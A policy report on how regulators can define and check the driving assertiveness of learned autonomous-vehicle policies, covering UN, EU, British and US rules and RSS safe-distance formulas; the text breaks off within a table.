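# How regulators can specify and verify the behaviour of learned driving policies in autonomous vehicles

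## Learned driving policies and the rules that apply to them

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that, while active, perform the whole driving task without human supervision. Each ADS has an operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its makers designed it for. *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal regulator for vehicle safety, uses much the same definition. Driverless taxis operate in parts of Atlanta, Austin, Las Vegas, Los Angeles and Phoenix, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026).

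The driving policy is the part of the ADS software that decides speed, path and manoeuvres from what the vehicle perceives. It determines how long a gap the car needs before it turns, how closely it follows, and whether it passes a cyclist or stays behind. Engineers used to write such decisions as rules or formulas. Increasingly they train a model on data instead, so no line of code sets how assertively the car drives. A regulator who wants to limit that assertiveness has to specify and check it some other way.

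### From perception to path

*Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design as a chain of modules for sensing, perception, planning and control. Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) supply raw data. Perception software uses this data to build a model of the surroundings, and prediction software estimates where other road users will go in the next few seconds. The planner then picks a speed and a path, which a controller turns into steering, throttle and braking.

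In a hand-written planner, engineers state the choice themselves, either as a plain rule, such as a minimum gap, or as a formula that weights several goals. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Vehicle Unprotected Left Turns Considering Drivers' Bounded Rationality* (2025) uses such a formula to model a left turn across oncoming traffic. A safety payoff falls as the two vehicles come nearer in time to the point where their paths cross, and an efficiency payoff falls with every second until the car reaches its exit lane. Weights set how much each payoff counts, and anyone who reads the model can find them.

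A learned policy gets its behaviour from training. In imitation learning, engineers record human drivers and adjust a neural network until its output matches what the humans did in the same situations. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), describes a well-known weakness of behaviour cloning, the simplest version of this method. Once the car strays a little from what the human drivers would have done, it enters situations that are rare in the recordings, where its errors grow and it can leave the route or crash. Developers have tried to fix this by adding artificial disturbances to the training data, so that the data also includes examples of recovery.

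Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error, usually in simulation. The policy tries actions, a reward function scores the results, and training shifts the policy towards actions that score well. Guan and colleagues find that reinforcement learning is less common in end-to-end driving than imitation. They find it most useful when added to imitation, to help the policy interact with other traffic and recover from its own mistakes.

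In an end-to-end model, engineers train the whole chain from sensor input to planned path or control command together, by imitation or reinforcement. The term is now used loosely, and Guan and colleagues point out that many such systems still contain recognisable intermediate outputs, such as maps of occupied space or lists of objects. So a maker's statement that its system is end-to-end does not establish whether an inspector could examine any of its intermediate steps.

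### One gap in traffic

Suppose a car is waiting to turn left in a country that drives on the right. An oncoming vehicle is 70 metres away, travelling at 50 km/h, and will reach the crossing point in about five seconds. The turn takes four seconds. Does the car turn now or wait?

A rule in the planner such as "turn only when the nearest oncoming vehicle is at least six seconds away" stays fixed, so an inspector can read the six-second threshold, demand seven seconds instead and confirm the change. If the planner uses a weighted formula, the inspector has to do some calculation but can still read the numbers.

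In a policy trained by imitation, the network's parameters determine which gaps the car accepts. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) note in *What's Really Different with AI?* that AI models can have up to trillions of interacting parameters, too many for a person to follow, and that slight changes in the input can change the output a great deal. Nobody chose a threshold for the gap; it emerged from how the recorded drivers turned, in which cities, and which recordings the engineers kept. There may not be a single threshold, since the network could accept a five-second gap in front of a van but refuse it in front of a motorcycle, or accept it only on dry roads. To find out, someone has to test the car on many gaps and record what it does.

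Reinforcement learning looks more promising for the inspector, because people do write the reward. *Compact Latent Coordination for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2026) gives a simulated vehicle 50 points for crossing a junction, takes away 300 for a collision, and takes away 5 for each one-second step that passes. Let *p* be the probability of a collision if the vehicle goes now, and *q* the probability if it first waits *k* seconds for another gap. Leave aside any discount on later rewards and assume that the crossing itself takes equally long either way. Then the average scores are:

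- going now: 50(1 − *p*) − 300*p* = 50 − 350*p*
- waiting: 50 − 350*q* − 5*k*

Going now scores better whenever *p* − *q* is less than *k*/70. Saving one second therefore offsets an increase of about 1.4 percentage points in collision probability, and saving ten seconds offsets 14. The paper's numbers thus set a rate of exchange between safety and time that no road authority would accept, although the paper describes them as a strict order of priority with safety first. With a collision penalty of 3,000, saving one second would offset about 0.16 points.

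Even so, an inspector cannot determine a policy's behaviour from its reward alone, because training only approximates the best behaviour under that reward and the network's estimate of *p* may be wrong. The reward does show how easily a policy can be made bolder or more cautious. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) reports on drivers trained in a racing game, where the default reward gave overtaking and collisions an equal weight of 0.5. A reward fitted to a preference for aggressive driving gave overtaking a weight of 2.7 and collisions almost none. One fitted to a timid preference gave overtaking a weight of zero and collisions 2.4, and the resulting driver was markedly conservative. Public roads are very different from a racing game, but developers of road vehicles have the same kind of weights to adjust.

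Some newer policies can change driving style in response to a written instruction, without retraining. The policy in *Drive My Way* (2026), when told to drive aggressively, looks for the earliest workable gap and starts overtaking quickly. *PersonaDrive* (2026) measured the effect in simulation. Average speed was 19.8% higher and acceleration 24.9% higher under the aggressive instruction than under the conservative one. On one route, the aggressive version overtook a cyclist at once, while the conservative version waited behind. When the researchers gave style instructions to a different model, SimLingo, speed rose by only 6.2% and acceleration did not change consistently with the instructed style. An instruction to drive conservatively is a poor specification because its effect depends on the model.

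New data can also unintentionally change how boldly the car drives. Retraining can alter parameters throughout a network, so recordings that engineers add to improve driving at roundabouts may also change which gaps the car accepts on a left turn. Modular designs offer some protection. Ullrich and colleagues explain that fixed interfaces let engineers update one module and re-check only that module, but that this safeguard reaches its limits as prediction and planning come to depend on each other.

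Hand-written planners are not fully legible either. Ullrich and colleagues describe how a car's aggressiveness can depend on the way its designers connect prediction to planning. If the software predicts other drivers' reactions to the car's own plan ("if I go, she will slow down"), the car drives more aggressively than if it predicts them independently of that plan. The software need not contain a parameter named "aggressiveness". In *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018) observed a similar effect in planners with an explicit cost function, where cars went from too conservative to too aggressive as engineers got better at optimising. Learned policies are still much less legible than hand-written ones, but the difference is one of degree.

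### Style, aggressiveness and risk tolerance

Driving style is the recurring pattern of speeds, gaps, accelerations and yielding that distinguishes one driver from another, even when both are safe. *Trade-off between jerk and time headway as an indicator of driving style* adopts psychologists' definition of it as "a habitual way of driving", characteristic of a driver or a group. This definition excludes skill and panic reactions in an emergency. It also does not mention conscious preference, so it applies easily to machines.

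Aggressiveness is harder to carry over. One definition in *A Review of Intelligent Driving Style Analysis Systems* is behaviour that intentionally raises the risk of collision, perhaps out of impatience or hostility. No test of a vehicle could establish such an intention, so a usable definition has to rest on the degree to which a vehicle takes small margins or makes other road users brake, wait or swerve for it.

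Risk tolerance is how much probability and severity of harm a policy accepts in exchange for progress. It may not match how the driving looks. A car that accelerates hard on an empty road has a sporty style but does not disturb anyone. A car that squeezes into a gap because the driver behind will almost certainly brake is aggressive, though the chance of a crash may be small. Nolte and colleagues examine the opposite case, in which a car passes parked vehicles too fast to stop for a pedestrian who steps out between them. Its driving can look smooth and polite even though the risk is serious.

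A cautious driving style does not guarantee safety either. *Long-Horizon Consistent and Interaction-Aware World Models for Multi-Style End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports 60 trials each of conservative, moderate and aggressive policies on a small, slow guided vehicle. The conservative policy kept an average minimum clearance of 1.41 metres, compared with 0.94 metres for the aggressive one. The moderate policy had the highest success rate, at 95%, compared with 88% for the aggressive one, but that difference of four trials is too small to rank the styles by safety.

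In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues tested the open-source system Autoware.Universe in simulation. They ran 91 versions of a left turn across oncoming traffic. They rated the car's behaviour before the paths crossed as ultra-conservative in 66% of cases and aggressive in 10%, and 2.6% of cases ended in a collision. The car also stopped unexpectedly at certain roundabouts.

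Stops of that kind endanger whoever is behind. Mcity's *Designing AVs to be safe, courteous starts with understanding how people think* (2022), from the University of Michigan's test centre, gives the example of a vehicle that creates a hazard for others by repeatedly braking hard where there is no safety risk. Timid driving can also prompt occupants to intervene. Pan, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *From perceived typicality of in-vehicle stylistic cues to autonomous vehicle acceptance*, cite a simulator study in which a defensive automated style tended to make occupants press the accelerator, while an aggressive one made them brake. Makers also have commercial reasons to avoid timidity. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) reports that Waymo has been trying to make its robotaxis "confidently assertive". A rule that only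 pushed for larger margins would therefore reduce one hazard but create another.

### Who is driving, and who gives permission

A driver assistance system steers and controls speed while a human must supervise and remains responsible. NHTSA made the same distinction in a January 2025 proposal, under which an automated driving system (ADS) performs the driving task with no expectation of an attentive human driver, whereas support features need continuous supervision. On the industry's scale of automation, which runs from Level 0 to Level 5, combined steering and speed assistance is Level 2. At Level 3, the system drives by itself in narrow conditions, and a human must take over when those end. At Level 4, it may need no human within its operational design domain (ODD). In principle, the same learned policy could run in a Level 2 car, where a human is supposed to catch an overly bold turn,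 and in a Level 4 car, where no human is expected to.

Governments admit these vehicles to the road by three main legal routes.

Under **type approval**, a government authority must approve a vehicle type before the maker may sell it. Much of the technical content of the approval rules comes from the United Nations vehicle forum, which adopted the first global regulations for automated driving systems (ADS) in June 2026. The EU runs its own approval system under Regulation 2018/858, which incorporates UN regulations either as requirements or as alternatives to EU legislation (European Commission, 2025).

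Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds a separate decision on whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally. According to the official notes, *Commentary on provisions of Act* (2024), the minister must have regard to a statement of safety principles both when authorising a vehicle and for as long as the authorisation lasts. *Why is the AV Act important?*, by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, notes that an authorised vehicle also needs type approval.

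**Self-certification, then investigation and recall.** The United States does not require federal approval before a vehicle is sold. Owens, in *NHTSA and the Future of Automotive Technology*, written while he led the agency, explains that makers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, which cover a relatively small part of a vehicle. Everything else is subject to a general requirement that a vehicle not present an unreasonable risk to safety. The Congressional Research Service adds that the standards mostly assume a human driver, and that investigations generally take 4 to 18 months. Since 2021 makers have also had to report crashes in which automation was in use within the preceding 30 seconds. States set their own conditions for operation, but the federal regulator usually deals with an aggressive driving policy only after it is on the road.

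### Three forms of requirement

Under any of these routes, a regulator can set requirements for the vehicle's behaviour, the outcomes of that behaviour, or the manufacturer's processes.

A requirement on observed behaviour specifies how the car must act in a situation, such as keeping a minimum gap in seconds, giving way to a pedestrian at a crossing, or not forcing others to brake hard. Such requirements suit learned policies because they apply however the system works internally. Nolte and colleagues make this argument, holding that engineers can define the ODD and the required behaviour first, without reference to the technology that will produce it. However, good behaviour is hard to define. *Being good (at driving)* (Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues, 2025) reviews proposals ranging from courteous to assertive to fuel-efficient driving, and finds no consensus on which qualities are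 best, partly because the answer depends on circumstances. The sections on written duties, distance formulas, driving style and machine-checkable traffic law each cover one way of defining good behaviour, and the section on scenario tests covers how to check whether a car meets the definition.

A requirement on measured outcomes limits crashes, injuries or deaths, usually by comparison with human drivers, and leaves driving style to the maker. But Fraade-Blanar and colleagues note that outcomes also depend on infrastructure, geography and how close emergency medical services are. Crashes and deaths are also rare. The Michigan data that Liu and colleagues use work out to about one crash per 330,000 miles of human driving, and Owens gives a US rate of 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles for 2019. A new system cannot build up that kind of mileage before approval, and a software update makes its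 existing record weaker evidence, because the new version may drive differently. The section on how much risk a vehicle may take or impose covers such targets.

Process requirements apply to the manufacturer's organisation. They cover audited safety management, records of testing, monitoring of vehicles in use, and a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The UN regulation, summarised in UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), contains all three forms of requirement but leans towards process. A session report on the drafts, reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs, describes them as relying more on the management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. Process requirements can keep applying each time a policy is retrained, which a single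 test before approval cannot do. However, a well-run company can follow every procedure and still release a car that drives too boldly, and without a behavioural limit an auditor has no number to judge the car against. The sections on evidence for learned policies and on changes after approval discuss this problem further.

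## What current rules ask for: a human yardstick and a list of duties

The UN's new regulations and Great Britain's draft safety principles both compare an automated driving system (ADS) with a good human driver. Like the EU's regulation on fully automated vehicles, they also list duties in everyday words, such as keeping an appropriate distance and not disrupting traffic unreasonably. A driving instructor would know roughly what these words mean, but a regulator judging a learned policy needs something more exact, because the policy contains no written following distance or safety margin to compare with them.

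### What the UN forum adopted

On 24 June 2026 the UN vehicle forum voted for two parallel regulations. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's type approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement, which also includes countries without type approval, such as the United States. Manufacturers will have to support their safety claims with simulation, proving-ground tests and real-world driving, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*.

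The vote did not make either text binding on manufacturers. In a notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) still listed No. 185 as a draft. It will be adopted and take effect after six months, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the agreement's members object. UN News had reported in June that the process would take about a month. The global regulation needs a further step in each country. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each member of the 1998 agreement starts its own process for adopting all or part of the text, or tells the forum why it cannot. Canada also has to pass domestic regulation first, as the law firm Bennett Jones notes in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*.

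The general safety requirement takes "a competent and careful human driver" as the minimum level of performance. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the trade association of the US car industry, quoted this wording from the January 2026 draft of the global regulation. The draft also contains more specific duties:

- The driving behaviour of the ADS must not cause collisions.
- The ADS must comply with the traffic rules of the area where it operates.
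- After a collision, the vehicle must stay where it is unless a road safety agent directs it to move.

No. 185 adds that the ADS must not unreasonably disrupt traffic. All of these duties rest on a general principle that the ADS must be free of unreasonable risk.

These duties are very likely still in the adopted texts. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks UN vehicle rules, reports that the last changes to No. 185 before the vote mostly concerned numbering and brackets, along with fallback and data recording. In *UN automated driving regulation a step change for global AV use*, the law firm Shoosmiths also lists obeying traffic rules and avoiding collisions among the adopted requirements, and says the requirements cover normal, critical and failure situations.

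The duty not to cause collisions does not rule out aggressive driving, because a car that pushes into small gaps and relies on other drivers to brake causes no collision as long as they do brake. Most countries' rules on giving way cover part of this behaviour, but they rarely state a gap in metres or seconds. The duty to avoid disruption addresses aggressiveness most directly, because it concerns what the car makes other people do.

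### When making others slow down is normal

A ban on disrupting traffic, if read literally, would stop a car from joining a busy motorway. UN working groups are writing a guidance and interpretation document to settle such questions. In April 2026 the United Kingdom proposed new wording on disruption, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises. It would let the ADS interact normally with traffic, even where other road users technically have to adapt their speed. The examples are joining from a slip road, slowing for traffic lights, and waiting at an unprotected turn, where the car must cross oncoming traffic that no signal is holding back.

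In two of these examples, the automated car makes the drivers behind it wait. Only the slip road example involves moving into another driver's path. None of the examples limits how hard the other driver may have to brake, and both lifting off the accelerator to let a car in and braking sharply count as adapting speed. The guidance therefore allows ordinary caution and merging, but the approval authority still has to decide what counts as "unreasonable".

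### Two ways to describe a careful driver

In May 2026 the United Kingdom proposed that manufacturers explain how they determine what a competent and careful driver would do, and how they apply the answer. The proposal, as summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), names two possible approaches.

One approach uses a reference driver, which can be a mathematical model with a fixed reaction time and fixed braking. The maker simulates a dangerous situation with this driver in control. If the reference driver avoids a collision, the ADS should too. (The section on distance, gap and braking formulas covers these models.) In the other approach, the maker lists the behaviours of a careful driver, such as slowing down beside a row of parked cars or hanging back from a wobbling cyclist, and shows that the ADS does the same.

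A July revision, also listed under GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, describes the benchmark as a general concept and a technology-neutral comparator. Manufacturers may combine approaches, and no single approach is presumed better. They must account for national differences and, if they use data about a population of drivers, select, process and interpret it appropriately.

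This flexibility is sensible in some ways, since a slow campus shuttle and a motorway lorry face different dangers, and one model driver would probably suit neither. But it also lets each maker choose the standard for its own product. One maker could define a noticeably bolder careful driver than another, and an authority could accept both definitions. Because members of the 1958 agreement recognise each other's approvals, one authority's leniency could then put the bolder car on roads in other countries.

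The guidance adds no obligations, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) reports that the drafting groups dealt with nearly 60 change requests in June and July 2026, and that the UN working party on automated vehicles has asked for a vote on the guidance in March 2027. No. 185 could therefore take effect about two months before the official explanation of its central benchmark.

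### AI in the UN rules

The UN rules do not forbid learned policies, but Bennett Jones reports one explicit limit: an ADS cannot rely on self-modifying systems that learn in real time. A policy whose parameters stay fixed while it drives is acceptable, whatever method produced them. The limit rules out a car that gradually comes to drive more boldly as it gains experience in traffic, but it does not stop the maker from training a version that does so and releasing it as an update, which the section on changes after approval discusses.

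No requirements exist yet specifically for end-to-end models. In October 2026 Japan proposed a way to work towards them, in a paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs. The paper lists three concerns: outsiders have little view of how such a model decides, its behaviour can be hard to reproduce, and investigators may be unable to find the root cause of an accident. It also lists two advantages, flexible responses to traffic and less need for detailed maps. Japan wants the UN group to identify the issues, then discuss whether end-to-end models need their own requirements, before drafting amendments. The group that will take up this work first meets on 7 December 2026 and has until January 2029 to deliver its drafts. Its mandate requires proposals to be based on performance and neutral between technologies, so a rule aimed at one kind of model may be hard to fit in.

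Some duties also lack a matching check. A British paper for the same October meeting compared the requirements in sections 6 and 7 of No. 185, including the duty on disruption in section 6, with section 8, which covers how the authority assesses them. It found that some requirements had no specific assessment provisions, and that some assessment provisions did not correspond to any requirement.

The UN's rules for driver assistance systems address verification more openly. Their text, published in the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, uses three grades of wording. "Shall" introduces a plain requirement. "Shall aim to" introduces something the system should generally do, though circumstances may sometimes prevent it. "Shall be designed to" introduces a requirement that is hard to verify from performance and easier to verify from the design, for example by analysing the system's control strategies.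 Checking the design works well for hand-written software. But nobody writes out the control strategy of a learned policy, so an inspector who cannot verify a duty from the car's performance may not be able to verify it from the design either.

### The EU's list of duties

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the type-approval rules for the ADS of fully automated vehicles. Under Annex II, the system must drive at a safe speed in normal traffic, keep an appropriate distance from other road users, adapt to surrounding traffic, including by not disrupting its flow, and show anticipatory behaviour.

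A second group of duties covers critical situations. According to a summary by the French transport ministry's DGITM (2022), the ADS must recognise the risk of a collision, carry out a suitable emergency manoeuvre, and avoid every collision that it can safely avoid. An inspector can check this last duty fairly easily, because speeds, distances and braking limits determine whether the car could have avoided a collision. The annexes also contain distance formulas for particular manoeuvres, which the next section explains.

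The duties for normal traffic are harder to check. A rule that speed must be safe and distance appropriate mostly restates what the regulator wants to find out. Anticipation is harder still to check, because the evidence for it comes before anything has happened. A careful driver slows down on seeing a bus at a stop, in case someone walks out from behind it. A test that begins when the pedestrian steps into the road can't show whether the car anticipated anything. In its *Response to the draft implementing act on certain automated driving systems*, the European Transport Safety Council, an independent road safety group, welcomed the duty to anticipate but objected that the draft's testing provisions did not guarantee that anyone would verify it. The group also found it unclear how an approval authority in one country would check that a car obeyed another country's traffic rules.

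Before the amended version of the regulation of 24 March 2026, makers could get approval only for small series, meaning limited numbers of each vehicle type. The amendment, published on EUR-Lex, lifts that limit for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at very low speed, and adds technical requirements and selected test scenarios for that use. The Commission presents valet parking as the starting point for lifting the limit, so the limit still applies to other uses, such as robotaxis on city streets. For now, the EU's general wording about distance and traffic flow governs only small numbers of vehicles in ordinary traffic, so authorities have some time to work out what the wording means.

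### Great Britain's statutory test

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle passes the self-driving test if it was designed with a feature intended to let it travel autonomously, and if the feature can do so safely and legally. The statement of safety principles that guides the minister must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that roads in Great Britain are safer than they would be without these vehicles.

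The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026) contains the draft statement, on which the government consulted until 9 September 2026. The draft sets the minimum at equivalence with careful and competent drivers and adds ten principles. A self-driving vehicle should:

1. follow traffic law and the Highway Code
2. keep control of the vehicle at all times
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards proactively
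4. adapt to road and weather conditions and keep safe margins
5. behave predictably and signal its intentions clearly
6. improve road safety for all, without a disproportionate increase in risk for any group
7. interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk in a collision
8. respond safely to the emergency services
9. drive itself only within the limits of its design
10. suit the territory where it will operate.

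The government took most of these from its 2025 call for evidence. It had asked what careful and competent driving consists of, and most respondents described behaviours, such as smooth control and anticipating hazards. The government decided against a numerical safety target, for reasons covered in the section on how much risk a vehicle may take or impose. Some respondents wanted a principle on explainability, meaning that someone can find out why the vehicle acted as it did. The government left this to other parts of the regulatory system, so the draft principles apply to a learned policy in the same way as to a hand-written one.

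The minister must have "particular regard" to the principles. They are considerations to weigh, so a vehicle can do poorly on one and still pass the test. None of the ten mentions keeping up with the flow of traffic, as the EU's duties do. A hesitant car might do poorly on predictability, but the list as a whole leans towards caution.

The government expects that vehicles which behave like careful and competent drivers will, as a group, be as safe as those drivers, and that roads will become safer as a result. Both expectations need evidence. A vehicle can behave well in every test and still fail badly in a situation too rare to appear in the tests. The effect on road safety also depends on what the new vehicles replace. If people use them for journeys they would otherwise have made by train, or not made at all, total harm could rise even though each mile is safer than one driven by a human.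 The government plans to publish a yearly report on how the vehicles perform, which would eventually show whether its expectations hold.

### How high to set the bar

The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission reviewed the subject before the Act and put forward three candidate standards:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault
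- safer overall than the average human driver.

These standards would treat a bold car differently. The average driver is a weak comparison because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. An ADS that is always sober and attentive could beat it while driving in a pushy way. A standard based on fault could miss a car that often brakes for no reason, because the car may be hit from behind repeatedly and the law would blame the other driver in many of those crashes. The competent and careful driver is a better comparison on both counts, because such a driver doesn't bully or startle other people.

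Everyone who responded to the Law Commissions agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they agreed on little else. The Scottish Law Commission lists the view that all three standards were too low. The Law Commissions left the choice to ministers. The previous government then proposed the competent and careful standard, which 56% of respondents to its consultation supported and 39% opposed. Some opponents wanted a more ambitious standard, while others doubted that automated vehicles could meet even this one.

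In the 2025 call for evidence, some respondents argued for a higher standard. They said that "careful and competent" is not demanding even for people, and is less so for machines that never tire. Others thought a higher standard would make the roads safer. A survey by DG Cities also found that raising the standard above careful and competent human driving could significantly increase public support. In six workshops that the transport department commissioned, participants moderately supported the careful and competent standard. They accepted it more readily once they understood that it was higher than average driving, though they often found the phrase ambiguous.

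Industry respondents, however, argued that nobody has defined a standard above "careful and competent", so nobody could measure it. They also pointed out that a higher standard would go beyond the UN regulation. The government accepted both arguments. It expects that extra national requirements would slow authorisation and delay the safety benefits.

The first of these arguments is weaker than it looks because, by the government's own account, the call for evidence produced no clear definition of careful and competent driving either. Respondents suggested many of the same behaviours for both standards. If inspectors would look for much the same behaviour under either standard, the higher one would mean little without harder tests. Alignment with the UN regulation is a better reason to stop at equivalence, since a maker could then use largely the same evidence in many countries.

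One respondent warned that under a higher standard, automated cars might seem too cautious and provoke human drivers to drive aggressively. That is a fair objection to overly cautious cars, but a car can be safer without being slower. If its sensors detect a hazard a second earlier than a person would, it can keep pace with traffic and still have more room to stop.

The United States offers some evidence on whether a higher bar is realistic. The government cites research by Waymo, covering 56.7 million miles without a human driver up to January 2025, which reports 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers have, 92% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians, and 82% fewer that injure cyclists. A study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles found reductions of 88% for property damage and 92% for bodily injury. These results are strong evidence that automated vehicles can be safer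 than the average driver. They do not show whether, or by how much, Waymo is safer than a careful and competent driver, who also crashes less than average. They also cover only one company, and none of the miles were on British roads.

### The United States and China

The United States has no federal benchmark of this kind in force. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026) describes state governments as the main authorities over how automated vehicles operate on public roads. NHTSA is updating its guidance, but the guidance is voluntary and would not oblige a maker to change how its cars drive. Comments are open until 31 July 2027. GlobalAutoRegs lists possible chapters on behavioural competencies, compliance with the laws of several jurisdictions, and the safety case.

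The UN's global regulation could change this if the United States wrote it into federal law. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation supported its adoption but told NHTSA that several provisions would not work as US standards. Federal law requires vehicle standards to be objective and measurable so that manufacturers can certify their own vehicles. The regulation's comparison with a competent and careful driver has no defined baseline and no method for showing equivalence. The Alliance also objects to the flat ban on causing collisions, because sensors can be blocked, other people behave unpredictably and no car can stop instantly. It adds that traffic laws differ from state to state and often require judgement.

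The objection about measurement is strong in a country that relies on self-certification, because no one but the maker decides in advance whether it has read a vague standard too generously. Under type approval an authority makes that decision, so a vague standard can still have an effect, though much depends on how strict the authority is. The Alliance asks for performance measures tied to specific scenarios, which would be easier to check. But it also wants the provisions on collisions and traffic rules to rest on the absence of unreasonable risk, which is no easier to measure than careful driving.

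China's representative told the UN working party in January 2026 that the country's corresponding regulation builds on the draft global regulation and adds more detailed provisions, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems: Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026). She welcomed the drafts but said more work was needed.

### Whose driving, and at which moment

The "competent and careful" standard excludes drunk and distracted drivers but still covers a wide range of others. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering an assessment that sets the level at that required to enter training as a driving examiner. Participants in the British workshops suggested the advanced driving test. Both standards are well above the level of an ordinary sober commuter. A manufacturer that starts from recordings of real traffic has to decide which drivers to leave out, and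 that choice affects driving style as well as safety. For instance, if it removes everyone who exceeds the speed limit, the remaining drivers may also be unusually slow to pull out at junctions.

The tenth British principle addresses part of this problem. Data used to judge a vehicle against human drivers must represent comparable places and circumstances, and drivers in Great Britain who are unimpaired, undistracted and follow traffic rules. This would stop a maker from justifying a car meant for London by comparing it with drivers in Phoenix. However, the principle does not expressly cover the recordings from which a policy learned to drive, which may come from anywhere.

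The result also depends on when the comparison with a careful driver starts. In the previous section's example, a car passes a row of parked vehicles. Suppose it is travelling at 50 km/h when a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead, and that a careful driver needs one second to react and then brakes firmly, at 7 metres per second squared. This driver needs about 28 metres to stop from 50 km/h and would hit the pedestrian, but needs only about 13 metres from 30 km/h. If the comparison starts when the pedestrian appears, the car passes the test, because a careful driver could not have stopped in time from 50 km/h either. If it starts earlier, the car fails, because a careful driver would have slowed down beside the parked vehicles.

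A comparison with a reference driver that takes over only in the emergency therefore leaves out any risk the car had already taken. The behaviour-based approach can detect that risk if parked vehicles are on the list. The UN regulation covers normal driving as well as critical situations, so an authority can insist on both kinds of comparison. The guidance favours neither approach, so the authority may have to ask for the behaviour-based one itself.

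It is also unclear whether the comparison applies to each decision or to the whole record. An ADS never gets tired, and over a year it may well have fewer crashes than careful drivers, but it may also make mistakes that no careful person would make, such as stopping for no reason at a particular roundabout. The UN wording refers to a level of safety, which suggests the overall record, while a list of behaviours suggests judging each situation separately. Britain's sixth principle limits how far a good overall record can make up for particular failings, because a vehicle that is safer for its passengers should not become disproportionately more dangerous for cyclists.

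### How assertive the car may be

The car must not cause collisions and must keep appropriate distances, which rules out the most reckless driving. The UN and EU texts also forbid it from disrupting traffic, which rules out the most timid driving. These duties still allow a wide range of driving styles in between.

The left turn from the previous section falls within that range. An oncoming car 70 metres away at 50 km/h will reach the crossing point in about five seconds, and the turn takes four. Some careful drivers would wait, which the draft UN guidance expressly treats as normal at such a turn, and others would go with a second to spare. If they went, the oncoming driver would probably slow down a little for comfort, which most people would call normal interaction. To arrive one second later than planned, a driver who takes a second to react would have to brake at about 1.1 metres per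 second squared, hardly more than lifting off the accelerator.

If the oncoming car is only 56 metres away, it will arrive just as the turning car clears its path. To leave the same two-second margin, the oncoming driver now has to brake at about 2.2 metres per second squared, which passengers would clearly notice. As the gap shrinks, normal interaction at some point becomes unreasonable disruption, but neither the careful-driver standard nor the list of duties defines that point. A maker that wants a more assertive car can have it accept smaller gaps with each new version of its policy and defend every step as something a competent and careful driver might do. An authority that wants to stop this needs a numerical limit, either for the gap the car must leave or for the braking it may impose on others.

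## Distance, gap and braking formulas

A formula can use the speeds of two vehicles, an assumed reaction time and assumed braking to calculate the smallest gap at which a driver can still stop in time. An inspector can compare this limit with the gap a car actually leaves. The limit depends heavily on the assumptions, so whoever chooses them also decides how small a gap the car may leave.

### The RSS following distance

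The best-known formula of this kind is part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules from the driving-technology company Mobileye. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposes RSS as an alternative to proving safety by mileage, which it estimates would take roughly 30 billion miles for a car a thousand times safer than human drivers. RSS is meant to define what the legal duty of care requires of a driver, precisely enough that someone could prove a car complies.

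Take one car following another. In the worst case, the front car brakes hard without warning and the rear car needs time to respond. Let *v* be the rear car's speed and *u* the front car's. The rear car takes *t* seconds to respond, may accelerate by up to *a* during that time, and then brakes by at least *b*. The front car brakes by at most *c*. The safe distance has four terms:

- *v* × *t*, the distance the rear car covers at its present speed before it responds
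- plus ½ × *a* × *t*², the extra distance if it happens to be accelerating
- plus (*v* + *a* × *t*)² / 2*b*, its braking distance from the speed it has reached by then
- minus *u*² / 2*c*, the distance the front car covers before it stops.

If the sum is negative, the safe distance is zero.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the rear car may accelerate at 2 metres per second squared (m/s²), and the front car can brake at 8 m/s². If the rear car responds in 1 second and brakes at 4 m/s², the formula gives a gap of 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres. If it responds in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s², the gap is 10 + 0.25 + 36.75 − 25 = 22 metres, which is about the distance an impatient commuter would leave.

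| Response time (s) | Own braking (m/s²) | Front car's braking (m/s²) | Safe distance (m) | Same gap in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 4 | 8 | 56.5 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 8 | 40.4 | 2.0 |
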